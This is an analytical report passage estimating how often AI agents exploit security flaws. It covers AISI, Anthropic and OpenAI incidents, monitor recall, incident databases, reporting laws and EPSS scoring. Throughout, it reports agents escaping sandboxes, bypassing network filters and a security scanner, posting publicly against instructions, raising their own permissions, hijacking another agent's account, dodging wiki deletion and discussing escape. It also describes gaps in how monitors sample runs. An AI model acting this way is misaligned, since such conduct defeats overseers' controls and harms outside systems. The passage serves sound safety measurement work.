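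At the extreme, there may have been only two independent events, one for each model. Two events in 122 runs give a rate of 1.6%, with an interval of 0.2% to 5.8%. Across both interpretations, the rate for this challenge could be anywhere from 0.2% to 15%. Mythos 5 still looks worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two-event count leaves little evidence of a difference.

AISI's rate of 8.2% is about 1,900 times Anthropic's 43 per million, although Mythos 5 accounts for most of the runs in AISI's count and one of the incidents in Anthropic's. Much of the gap comes from differences in the runs themselves. Every AISI run had open internet access and the same difficult challenge, while Anthropic's 141,006 runs covered many tests. AISI also counted attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only runs that got into somebody's system. The most serious attempts in AISI's count failed, in one case because a human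 maintainer refused to approve the malicious code.

In a number of these runs too, the task appeared blocked, because a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks this may have pushed agents toward methods that weren't permitted, but that it does not fully explain their behavior, because some acted this way even with the instructions they needed. If AISI published the ten runs split by whether the prompt was faulty, readers could directly measure how much a blocked task raises the attempt rate in a real environment.

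The strict count is zero in 122 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

### Incidents with no denominator

Other incidents have a known numerator at best. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages on a German wiki over six weeks, under 3,700 names. The agents were probably being tested internally, in an environment meant to stop them from posting on the internet. They shared test answers and discussed ways around their restrictions. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* adds that when the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup page with a name starting with "ZZZ" so it would last longer. OpenAI has acknowledged the episode and calls it misalignment.

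One agent can use several names, so the 3,700 names are not a count of runs. METR found that a name on the July message board usually belonged to a single agent. If the same was true of the wiki, about three times as many agents took part in it as on the board. The wiki agents count on the broad reading. Whether they count on the strict one depends on how they got online, and discussing an escape is not the same as attempting one. The wiki activity was under way in June, between the first OpenAI episodes and the Hugging Face attack, so it may belong to the same chain of events. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

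OpenAI had another breakout after it tightened its security. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes a training run on September 20 in which an agent used a gap in the sandbox's network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. This is probably a strict case, because the agent got past a filter that was in force.

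According to Stan, it was OpenAI's first incident of this kind since July. The rate depends on how many training episodes the company ran in those two months, which is not known. If OpenAI ran 3 million sandboxes a day, the capacity of one unit of DeepSeek's training platform, the two-month total would be about 180 million and the rate about 0.56 per 100 million. That is just below the interval for Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, but the closeness means little because the sandbox figure comes from another company. The number of runs is also unknown for ROME, an experimental agent from Alibaba that opened connections out of its training environment.

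### Shared causes and the timing of discoveries

Adding up incidents across organizations would count some causes more than once. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests that Irregular had built. On July 29, Irregular notified OpenAI of a case that closely resembles Anthropic's Opus 4.7 incident. According to OpenAI, its models were taking a hacking test in which the fictional target's name matched a real web domain, and a misconfiguration let a model reach and exploit the real website. The five incidents at the two companies may therefore result from one evaluator's mistake, and they provide much less evidence about how often test environments are misconfigured than five unrelated cases would. They do provide some evidence about behavior, since models from two developers attacked a real target when the same kind of error let them reach one.

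The dates are also a misleading guide to whether agents suddenly became more dangerous in the summer, because they partly reflect how hard people were looking. Most of these incidents became public between July and September, but Anthropic's date back to January and April, and it found them because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to contact at first had not noticed the intrusions, so without a search those events would probably never have been counted.

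The table below lists the incidents separately, even where they may share a cause. "Off" in the safeguards column means the organization had disabled or reduced the protections that accompany its released models.

| Setting | Reading | Events | Runs | Safeguards | How and when found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training and hacking tests, May to July | Strict | One chain of at least four episodes | About 700 in the Hugging Face attack, out of tens of thousands | Off | Security alert on July 19, linked to Hugging Face on July 20 |
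| Anthropic: hacking tests, January to July | Broad | Four incidents, probably with one shared cause | 6 of 141,006 in the first review; 7 among 481 million transcripts | Off | Anthropic's own searches, in July and August |
| AISI: hacking test, July 25 to 28 | Borderline broad | Between 2 and 10 | 10 of 122 | Off | Security alert about unusual traffic on July 28 |
| OpenAI: hacking test built by Irregular | Broad | One | Unknown | Unclear | Notice from Irregular on July 29 |
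| Ars Technica: OpenAI agents on a public wiki, around June | At least broad | One, possibly part of the chain in the first row | 3,700 names; number of runs unknown | Unclear | Outside researchers, public on September 4 |
| Stan: OpenAI training run, September 20 | Probably strict | One | One, out of an unknown total | Unclear | Automatic alert after about 12 minutes |

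## What monitoring logs and incident databases record

Nearly all the incidents counted so far happened in testing or training. Evidence about agents doing real work comes mainly from developers' monitoring logs of the agents their own staff use and from public databases of AI incidents. Each developer's logs cover only one company, but they include the number of runs, so they can be used to calculate a rate. Public databases cover many companies but include only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, out of an unknown number of runs.

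### OpenAI's log of internal coding runs

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures from a system that monitors the coding agents its staff use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the system had covered tens of millions of runs in five months. An AI model reads each run, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes of its end and sends suspicious ones to people. No real run triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behavior such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately provoking misbehavior.

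If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 90 million, the figures imply the following:

| Quantity | 20 million runs | 90 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate alerts per million runs | 50 | 11 |
| Upper limit on highest-severity runs per million, if the monitor catches all of them | 0.15 | 0.033 |
| The same limit if the monitor catches 10% | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Exploiting runs expected at the earlier example's rate of one in 5 million | 4 | 18 |

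The upper limits come from the rule of three. It is unclear which limit applies, because OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how many events the monitor misses in open-ended traffic.

The moderate alerts don't measure exploitation either, because they mix deliberate tests with real work and the monitor flags any conflict with the user's intent or the company's security rules. The monitor could have flagged all the exploiting runs in the table's last row among its 1,000 moderate alerts or missed them all, so the published totals neither support the example's rate nor rule it out.

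At least one case from ordinary office work fits the strict definition of an attempt. After getting an "Access is denied" error, an agent tried several ways around the restriction, disguising what it was doing, before it switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this. Rewording the instructions made similar incidents rarer but did not end them. OpenAI gives no count of strict attempts.

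The monitor covers more than 99.9% of traffic. The remainder, mostly from custom or local setups, could still be tens of thousands of runs. Those runs would account for half of all events only if they were about a thousand times as risky as monitored ones, so the monitor's unknown recall is probably a bigger problem than this gap in coverage.

### The long-running model

A log that shows no incidents for one model is also weak evidence about the next model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. After giving some staff access, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a sandbox restriction, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox.

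In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them to GitHub, a public code-sharing site that the sandbox blocked. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent about an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox, and posted its result publicly. Earlier models had given up on that step. This meets the strict reading because the model defeated a working control and had been told to post only to Slack. The conflicting instructions make it a weaker sign of disregard for limits than if the model had been given only a plain prohibition, but they don't explain why it tried to get around a blocked connection.

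In the other case, the model noticed that other systems had private solutions to its problem and tried to get them from the evaluation software. A security scanner blocked the attempt, and the model found a way past it. The model stated that this was the purpose, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning.

OpenAI presents these cases as lessons from internal use, but it calls the benchmark work an internal evaluation, and the second case also involved an evaluation system. Both may therefore count as testing if classified by purpose. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many runs the model made or how many went wrong, so readers can't calculate a rate from its account. The account shows that persistence can raise both the attempt rate and the success rate. An operator who had estimated these rates from earlier models, which gave up, would have underestimated both.

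OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the environments where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. Like Anthropic's search for incidents it already knew about, this replay measures recall on familiar cases.

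The severity scale also doesn't match the definition of exploitation. In one of the low-severity misses, the model tried for no good reason to access computing resources belonging to other OpenAI employees, and failed. This is arguably attempted exploitation on the broad reading, but counting only severe alerts would leave it out.

### How much Anthropic's monitors see

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives more detail about monitoring coverage than about events. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report, the company monitors all of some categories of internal traffic and as little as 0.02% of others. The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating all happened in a category it sampled at 0.2%.

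If Anthropic's 0.2% sample consists of whole runs, the monitor has a 1 in 500 chance of reading any given harmful run. If it consists of single requests to the model, the monitor has a 63% chance of reading at least one request from a harmful run that makes 500, though that request may look harmless on its own. METR's outside review also found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring.

The number of runs people can read further limits the count. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of a second stage that filters out false alarms, after which researchers read about 50 runs a week. The filter cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. If the number of suspicious runs doubled while reviewers still read 50 a week, the count of confirmed events might hardly change.

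The same Anthropic report describes an event the monitors could not have caught. An employee whose AI use was outside both logging and monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of outdated instructions, the agent launched other agents with their permission checks off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic learned of it from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, which would make this an accident, but cannot confirm this without a record. An exploit there that did no visible damage would probably have gone unnoticed.

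Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. The company also searched recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden external resources, but it found various misconfigurations that models had used. Those uses may count as exploitation on the broad reading, but Anthropic does not say how many there were. Wider monitoring should also increase the number of recorded events, even if the agents' behavior stays the same.

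### What a monitor's recall is made of

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from a research center on AI governance, concludes that outsiders cannot judge the overall effectiveness of either company's monitoring. Both companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. Anthropic publishes how often the monitor flags them but not how often they survive the later filters and reach a person. GovAI asks companies to report the missing shares, along with the delay before detection. Multiplying the shares gives an estimate of recall:

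recall = (share of runs monitored) × (share of harmful runs that reach a reviewer) × (share of those that the reviewer escalates)

Suppose a company monitors 50% of its runs, the first stage flags 80% of the harmful ones, the filter keeps half of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they see. Recall is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16%, so each confirmed event represents about six real ones. Correcting only for the 80% flagging rate would give 1.25 real events per confirmed event.

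GovAI warns that the middle and last shares are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. Blatant sabotage is probably easier to flag in a transcript than an agent's use of an overly broad password to finish a job.

### How an event gets into a public database

Some public catalogs depend on the same company logs. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Anthropic's system cards (the documents that accompany its models) supplied 21 of them, METR's own evaluations 18, an OpenAI blog post three, and companies that asked to remain anonymous two. METR finds that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, which is nearly inevitable because an incident that left no usable record would be unlikely to reach the list. METR cannot rule out much more severe cases that nobody caught or disclosed.

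General databases rely mostly on the press. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and groups public accounts of the same event into one record. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has an incidents monitor that groups news articles and uses AI to label them. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, runs a scheme in which contributors share reports in confidence and receive anonymized ones, so outsiders can't count its entries.

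*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the path to a public database as a funnel. Somebody must detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure and record it. The record must then reach a person who reports it, and the report must be picked up by the database and judged to be within scope. If half of the remaining events pass each of these six steps, 1.6% of all events reach the database. If only 5% pass the first step and half of the remaining events pass each later one, 0.16% reach it.

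Cases of an agent exploiting its own security flaws are especially likely to drop out at the first two steps. The agent often exploits a flaw to finish its task, so the user sees the work completed. An outside victim who notices an intrusion has no obvious reason to suspect an AI agent rather than a human attacker. Harm is more likely to get through the funnel if it is dramatic, clearly related to AI, and done to vocal, well-resourced, English-speaking victims. Most exploitation of an agent's own flaws does not fit that description.

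### Who started it

To count agent-initiated exploitation, a database would have to record whether a person directed the event, which the main databases don't require. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which introduces a database specifically for agents, notes that the AI Incident Database covers autonomy only in an optional set of labels. A label for autonomy also wouldn't show who started the event, since an agent can carry out an attacker's orders with great autonomy. Entries in the OECD monitor may describe how an agent failed, but no core field requires this.

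*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) labels whether an attacker was present in each incident. The team's AI agents collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and checked each against the most detailed source available. They corrected 76 records, found two that contradicted their sources and could not confirm seven. One of the two was a headline that blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

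Of the 199 incidents that met the study's criteria, 72 caused real-world harm. Only 10 of those involved an attacker, and only two of the 10 used prompt injection. By contrast, prompt injection made up 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products. When an AI model relabeled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, it agreed in 66 cases on whether there had been an attacker, so the count of 62 incidents without an attacker could be off by several.

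However, "no attacker" covers much more than agent-initiated exploitation. The most common cause among the 72 incidents was acting on the wrong target (23), such as deleting a live database instead of a test copy, and most such cases are accidents. The closest categories are incidents in which the agent went beyond its scope (10) and incidents in which the harm was a breach of containment (10). These may overlap, so 10 to 20 of the 72 incidents (14% to 28%) are good candidates for agent-initiated exploitation. The 72 could also include incidents that began in a developer's test, because "real-world harm" describes the outcome and not the setting.

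Wang and colleagues then rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline. Each rebuild included the hazard that the report had blamed, and most also had a control version without it. Five recent models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. In September, the Australian government began investigating a case in which an OpenAI agent got into government health portals. In a replication based on that case, the models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs (exact 95% interval 68% to nearly 100%).

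All of those runs contained a known hazard, so the percentages don't estimate the rate across ordinary runs. Incident databases seem more useful for supplying realistic test scenarios than for counting incidents.

### Incidents from social media posts

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute, tried to get around the press by searching X for transcripts that users had posted. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI together with scheming or an alarmed reaction and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They then narrowed the collection in stages:

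| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap AI model considered possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Distinct incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

On a sample of 52 posts, the stronger model agreed with the human consensus slightly better than two human reviewers agreed with each other. But 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, meaning the evidence was partial, the behavior was minor or there were doubts about credibility. Screenshots, unlike linked chats, are easy to fake, and the researchers relied mainly on the AI model to filter out fakes.

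The collection covers "scheming-related" behavior, which includes lying about finished work and ignoring a command to stop. In the only incident that scored 8, an agent published a blog post attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code, but the agent did not exploit a security flaw.

Other entries do seem to fit. An OpenAI coding agent in read-only mode acknowledged the restriction in its reasoning, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. An agent whose owner had revoked its access to a chat service took over another agent's account to keep posting. Both appear to be strict cases in ordinary use. In a third entry, a coding agent that was supposed to create a demo account used stored credentials to give the account a paid subscription, which counts at least on the broad reading. If even one of these posts is genuine, such exploitation occurs in public deployment. Shaffer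 Shane and colleagues do not report how many of the 698 incidents are of this kind, so the collection doesn't show how common such exploitation is.

### Counting the same thing once or 698 times

The OECD monitor also has an entry for this study, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (OECD, 2026), which treats the entire collection as a single incident with 15 news articles attached. The same evidence can therefore be counted as one event, 15 reports or 698 incidents. The automatic labels are inconsistent even within this entry, with 14 articles classified as reports of an incident and one as a report of a hazard.

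Incident databases can also overcount. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that one product can generate many incidents and that databases may record related events separately. A burst of exploitation with a single cause, like the one at OpenAI in July, could be recorded once or dozens of times.

Press coverage also distorts comparisons between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analyzed 1,901 incidents, notes that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. The count partly reflects how many people use OpenAI's products and how many journalists write about them.

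Trends are just as hard to interpret without a count of agent runs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in their first month and 319 in their last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming does not explain all of the rise, but more use might. Weekly users of OpenAI's Codex rose more than fivefold between January and June, and if use of agents in general grew that fast over the winter, incidents per run may not have risen at all. The trend in Wang and colleagues' catalog is ambiguous for the same reason. Its incidents without an attacker grew from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker grew only from 50 to 59.

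Changes in public attention affect how many incidents are reported. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, which can look like a rise in incidents, while events that have become routine get less coverage. The paper suggests that underreporting is probably by far the larger effect. If so, the number of incidents could be rising even if the number of reports stays flat.

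### Estimating what two lists both missed

When two lists cover the same kind of event, their overlap contains some information about what both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose list A has n₁ events, list B has n₂, and m events are on both. If the lists are independent, the share of A's events that B also caught (m/n₁) should match the share of all N events that B caught (n₂/N). Solving for the total gives

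N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The formula fails when the lists are not independent. In each row below, the true total is 100 events and each list has 20:

| How the lists relate | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 100 |
| Both draw on the 25 events that reached the press, and each finds 80% of them | 16 | 25 |
| Each list's editors avoid events that the other already has | 1 | 400 |

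The middle row shows the usual problem with counting AI incidents. Lists that share a source overlap too much, so the formula estimates only how many events reached that source and omits the 75 that never did.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public repository of AI incidents, as of June 2026. Among incidents with "agent" in the title, AIAAIC had 20, the AI Incident Database had 16, and six were in both. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53 incidents, of which the two databases had recorded 30. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimate to 50, with a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 72. Because both databases rely on press reports, 50 is best read as a low estimate of how many such incidents became public.

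The same study shows how missed matches inflate the estimate. A broader search for incidents of all kinds in which agents failed their users returned 979 records from the two databases, with only 29 duplicates. If the records divide between the databases in proportion to their size, the formula gives about 7,900 incidents. Most of that total may be an artifact, because a search can miss an incident in one database that it finds in the other, which lowers the measured overlap.

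Inside a company, the monitor's alerts and the employees' own reports can serve as the two lists. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. The overlap m then equals the length of the employee list, and the formula implies that the monitor missed nothing. If employees had reported 10 events, for example, the exact 95% interval for the monitor's recall would be 69% to 100%. But GovAI objects that employees may notice only obvious misbehavior, which would also be the easiest for a monitor to catch.

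A better second list would come from a source that misses incidents for different reasons than the first, such as network traffic records or complaints from outside organizations. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may miss an exploit if the reasoning sounds innocent, but the agent's connections still appear in the traffic records. An alert about unusual traffic revealed AISI's incident in July.

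### What reporting laws will add

Three US states have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give them 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and requires annual independent audits from 2028.

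These laws remove one reason the worst events go uncounted, because a developer that knows of such an event must now report it. They will add little to a count of ordinary exploitation, because the threshold is high. California's definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that raises its own permissions to save a file would fall far below this threshold. The duty to report also rests on developers, while many events will happen in customers' systems, and events that nobody detects will still go unreported.

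Readers outside government will see even less. California keeps individual reports confidential and plans to publish anonymized annual summaries, which do not have to include the number of runs. European rules may produce more detailed reports. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a draft code of practice under the EU's AI Act committed developers to describe the chain of events and the root cause of a serious incident as far as they could reconstruct them. Such a description would often show who started the incident.

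Even detailed voluntary disclosures can omit the information needed to calculate a rate. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation its 141,006 reviewed runs covered. Without that breakdown, outsiders cannot calculate a rate for a particular model. In September, Anthropic announced a regular process for publishing findings about model behavior, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. If those criteria stay fixed and each report includes the number of runs and the monitor's recall, a change in the published count would be much better evidence of a change in the agents.

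## What exploit-prediction models can and cannot supply

Logs and databases record past events. For flaws in ordinary software, security teams also have a forecast, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which gives each flaw in the public vulnerability catalog a daily probability that somebody will try to exploit it within the next 30 days. An EPSS score cannot be used as the value of any factor in the equation for p, because it describes a different kind of event. But EPSS is a good template for a forecast about agents, since it turns scattered evidence into probabilities that are tested against later events.

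### How EPSS works

Companies typically fix only 10% to 15% of their open vulnerabilities each month, so they must choose which to fix first. FIRST, the association of security teams that publishes EPSS scores, explains in *The EPSS Model* how EPSS ranks vulnerabilities.

The inputs to exploit-prediction models are facts about each flaw. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists the software's vendor, the flaw's age, keywords in its description, severity ratings, online mentions and public exploit code. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST white paper by Mell and Spring (2025), puts the total number of inputs at several thousand.

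The label, or outcome to predict, is exploitation activity detected by sensors, which include decoy systems, intrusion detectors and monitoring software on individual machines. The sensors record the date of each attempt, and failed attempts count too.

The developers then use machine learning to find which inputs tend to precede exploitation. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes the first version as a logistic regression, simple enough for a spreadsheet, that predicted exploitation in the first year after a flaw's publication. Later versions are more complex and predict exploitation over the next 30 days. To test a model, the developers hold out the latest two months of data, train the model on the 12 months before that, and compare its forecasts with what happened in the held-out months. Once a model is in use, they update its inputs and publish new scores every day.

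The model's developers deliberately excluded a flaw's own record of past exploitation from the inputs. When they tried including it, the model gave very low scores to every flaw without such a record, although the record may be missing only because no sensor was in place to detect exploitation. Without this input, the model can give a low score to a flaw that attackers are already using. FIRST advises users to let direct evidence of exploitation override the score.

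FIRST illustrates the benefit with data from October 2023, when attackers tried to exploit 3,852 of 139,473 flaws. A company that fixed every flaw with a severity rating of at least 7 out of 10 would have fixed 57% of all flaws, including 82% of the exploited ones, but only 4% of its fixes would have gone to exploited flaws. If it had instead fixed every flaw with an EPSS score of at least 10%, it would have fixed 2.7% of all flaws, including 63% of the exploited ones, and 65% of its fixes would have gone to exploited flaws.

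The current version, EPSS v5, came out on June 15, 2026, and covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security, which trains the model, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* an accuracy score of 0.633 on data from May, compared with 0.514 for the previous version. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1.

This accuracy score measures whether a model ranks exploited flaws above the others. Halving every probability would leave the ranking and the score unchanged. The score therefore doesn't show whether attackers exploit 10% of the flaws rated at 10%, a property called calibration. Empirical Security says it also improved calibration, but the announcement gives no figure. Estimating a rate requires good calibration, though a security team deciding what to fix first mainly needs good ranking.

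Probabilities can also change greatly between model versions. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* shows one flaw's score rising roughly 18-fold, from 0.04% to 0.71%, on the day v5 was due. The new model is the most likely cause.

### What share of flaws attackers ever exploit

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). To be listed, a flaw must have a CVE number, an available fix or workaround, and relevance to US government systems or critical infrastructure. In December 2024 the catalog had 1,228 entries, about 0.5% of all published flaws. A June 2026 directive requires federal civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous exploited flaws within three days (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). *Ties at the Top* (2026) points out that the listing date does not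 show when exploitation began.

Mell and Spring wanted to estimate how many exploited flaws such catalogs miss. Their measure, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), combines a flaw's successive EPSS scores into the probability that somebody has exploited it at some point:

LEV ≥ 1 − ∏(1 − EPSSᵢ × dᵢ/30)

EPSSᵢ is the score at the start of window i, and dᵢ is the number of days in that window, which is 30 except perhaps in the last one. If a flaw had scores of 5%, 10% and 16% in three full windows, LEV is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.84, or about 28%. Small scores add up over time, as in Mell and Spring's example of a WordPress plug-in flaw that never scored above 16% but has a LEV of 70% over 20 windows.

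Mell and Spring present LEV as a lower bound, because exploitation in one month makes exploitation in later months more likely than EPSS assumes. The same tendency can make LEV too high. Suppose 100 flaws each have a score of 5% every month, and attackers exploit the same five flaws every month. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but after 20 months LEV is 64% for every flaw, which implies 64 exploited flaws instead of five. Mell and Spring acknowledge that the formula could amplify errors if its independence assumption is wrong, and that LEV's margin of error is unknown.

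The published estimates of the share of flaws ever exploited differ widely:

| Basis | Share exploited |
|---|---|
| CISA's catalog, December 2024 | 0.5% |
| Earlier study cited by Mell and Spring | 5% |
| Empirical Security's list of 19,000 known exploited flaws, out of 318,000 | 6% |
| LEV, flaws published since March 2023 | 1.5% |
| LEV, flaws published since February 2022 | 4.7% |
| LEV, flaws published since April 2021 | 8.7% |
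| LEV, all flaws | 14.6% |

The best-supported figure is 5% to 6%, because it comes from observed exploitation and its scope is broader than CISA's. The LEV estimate for all flaws implies that about 40,000 have been exploited, twice as many as Empirical Security knows of. Either sensors have missed half of them or the formula overestimates. LEV figures are lower for newer flaws partly because attackers have had less time to exploit them.

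Empirical Security's press release *Latest version of the industry's leading exploitation prediction model* puts the share of flaws ever exploited at only about 1 in 40, which conflicts with the company's own list of 19,000 exploited flaws. The figure is probably the share for one test period, because it matches the 0.025 score for random guessing, and on a measure of this type that score normally equals the share of exploited flaws in the test data.

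### How often people exploit agent software

In August 2026, the security company Expel examined more than 1,250 flaws in software from 50 AI vendors and found evidence of exploitation for 4.2%, or about 53. This is close to the share for all software, but the comparison is rough. Expel counted high EPSS scores and published demonstration code as evidence, so its figure is too high as a measure of actual attacks. But most of these flaws are new, and the LEV estimate for flaws published since March 2023 is only 1.5%, so attackers may be exploiting AI software sooner than other software.

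Some agent software is certainly a target. Langflow, a tool for building agents and workflows, has entered CISA's catalog at least four times:

- In May 2025, with a flaw in the most severe rating band, reported by Paganini (2025), in *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*.
- In March 2026, with a flaw that attackers had started exploiting within 20 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list*.
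- In July 2026, with a flaw that let one user run another's workflows. SIRP's *CVE-2026-55255* shows an EPSS score of 23% for it.
- In August 2026, with a code-injection flaw, reported by Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*.

Expel tracks 121 Langflow flaws, and four of them (3.3%) are in the catalog, about seven times the share for all published flaws. Langflow is an extreme case, so 3.3% is not a base rate for agent software in general.

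SC Media's *CISA adds n8n RCE flaw to list of known exploited vulnerabilities* describes another flaw in the catalog, this one in n8n, an automation platform people use to build agents. In September, CISA added a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway to many AI models. The flaw could let an outsider reach the tools connected to LiteLLM. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that attacks on such systems have involved stealing credentials and mining cryptocurrency.

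The highest EPSS scores that Expel lists for each product in August vary greatly:

| Software | What it is | Highest EPSS score |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Tool for building agents and workflows | 100% |
| Flowise | Tool for building agents and workflows | 90% |
| LiteLLM | Gateway to many AI models | 89% |
| LangChain | Framework for AI applications | 45% |
| Claude Code | Anthropic's coding agent | 30% |
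| OpenClaw | Personal agent that users host themselves | 8% |

The number of known flaws in a product predicts these scores poorly. Expel tracks about 100 flaws in OpenClaw, nearly as many as in Langflow. Their scores likely differ because Langflow often runs on servers that anyone on the internet can find, while many people run OpenClaw on their own machines, where attackers and sensors have less access. The scores of the six Langflow flaws that Expel singles out add up to about 3.9, so if the scores are well calibrated, we should expect attackers to try to exploit about four of the six within 30 days.

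### Why the scores do not transfer to agents

Three of those six Langflow flaws are missing or faulty login checks, which matter greatly to an outside attacker but little to an agent that the operator has already let into Langflow. Conversely, a flaw with a score near zero may let an agent get past a restriction.

Many of the weaknesses that agents use have no EPSS score, because EPSS covers only published flaws with a CVE number. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out through JFrog's package service, Artifactory, using a flaw that was unknown at the time. Willison (2026) noted that JFrog's release notes later listed eight CVE numbers credited to OpenAI. At Anthropic, the decisive weakness was an internet connection left open, a fault in one installation that would not normally get a CVE number. BTW Media adds that the models then got into the outside companies' systems through basic weaknesses,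 not zero-days.

While the agents' break-out was in the news, human attackers were exploiting another Artifactory flaw that let them obtain administrator rights without a password, The Stack reported. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-82329* shows an EPSS score of only 1% for that flaw after CISA had listed it as exploited. By November 26 the score had risen to 14.3%, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-82329*. EPSS had no forecast at all for the flaw the agents used. EPSS scores would therefore have helped little in this case, though one product is weak evidence about EPSS in general.

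The labels also capture exploitation by agents poorly. EPSS's sensors mostly detect attacks on companies' systems and decoys, so they would miss an agent probing an internal service from inside a sandbox. When they do detect an agent's traffic, their data can't reliably show whether a person ordered it. CISA's catalog has the same ambiguity. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* reports that CISA has listed two flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited, one in Artifactory and one in the Linux kernel. People may have exploited them too, but readers can no longer assume that people exploited every flaw in the catalog.

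Even with correct labels, EPSS would give the wrong kind of probability. It estimates the chance of at least one attempt anywhere in the world within 30 days. That chance depends on the number of opportunities as well as the attempt rate, as does the chance of at least one event in a fleet of agents, so the rate can't be inferred from a worldwide score. An estimate for agents must also include the controls in their particular environment, such as a sandbox, which EPSS leaves out.

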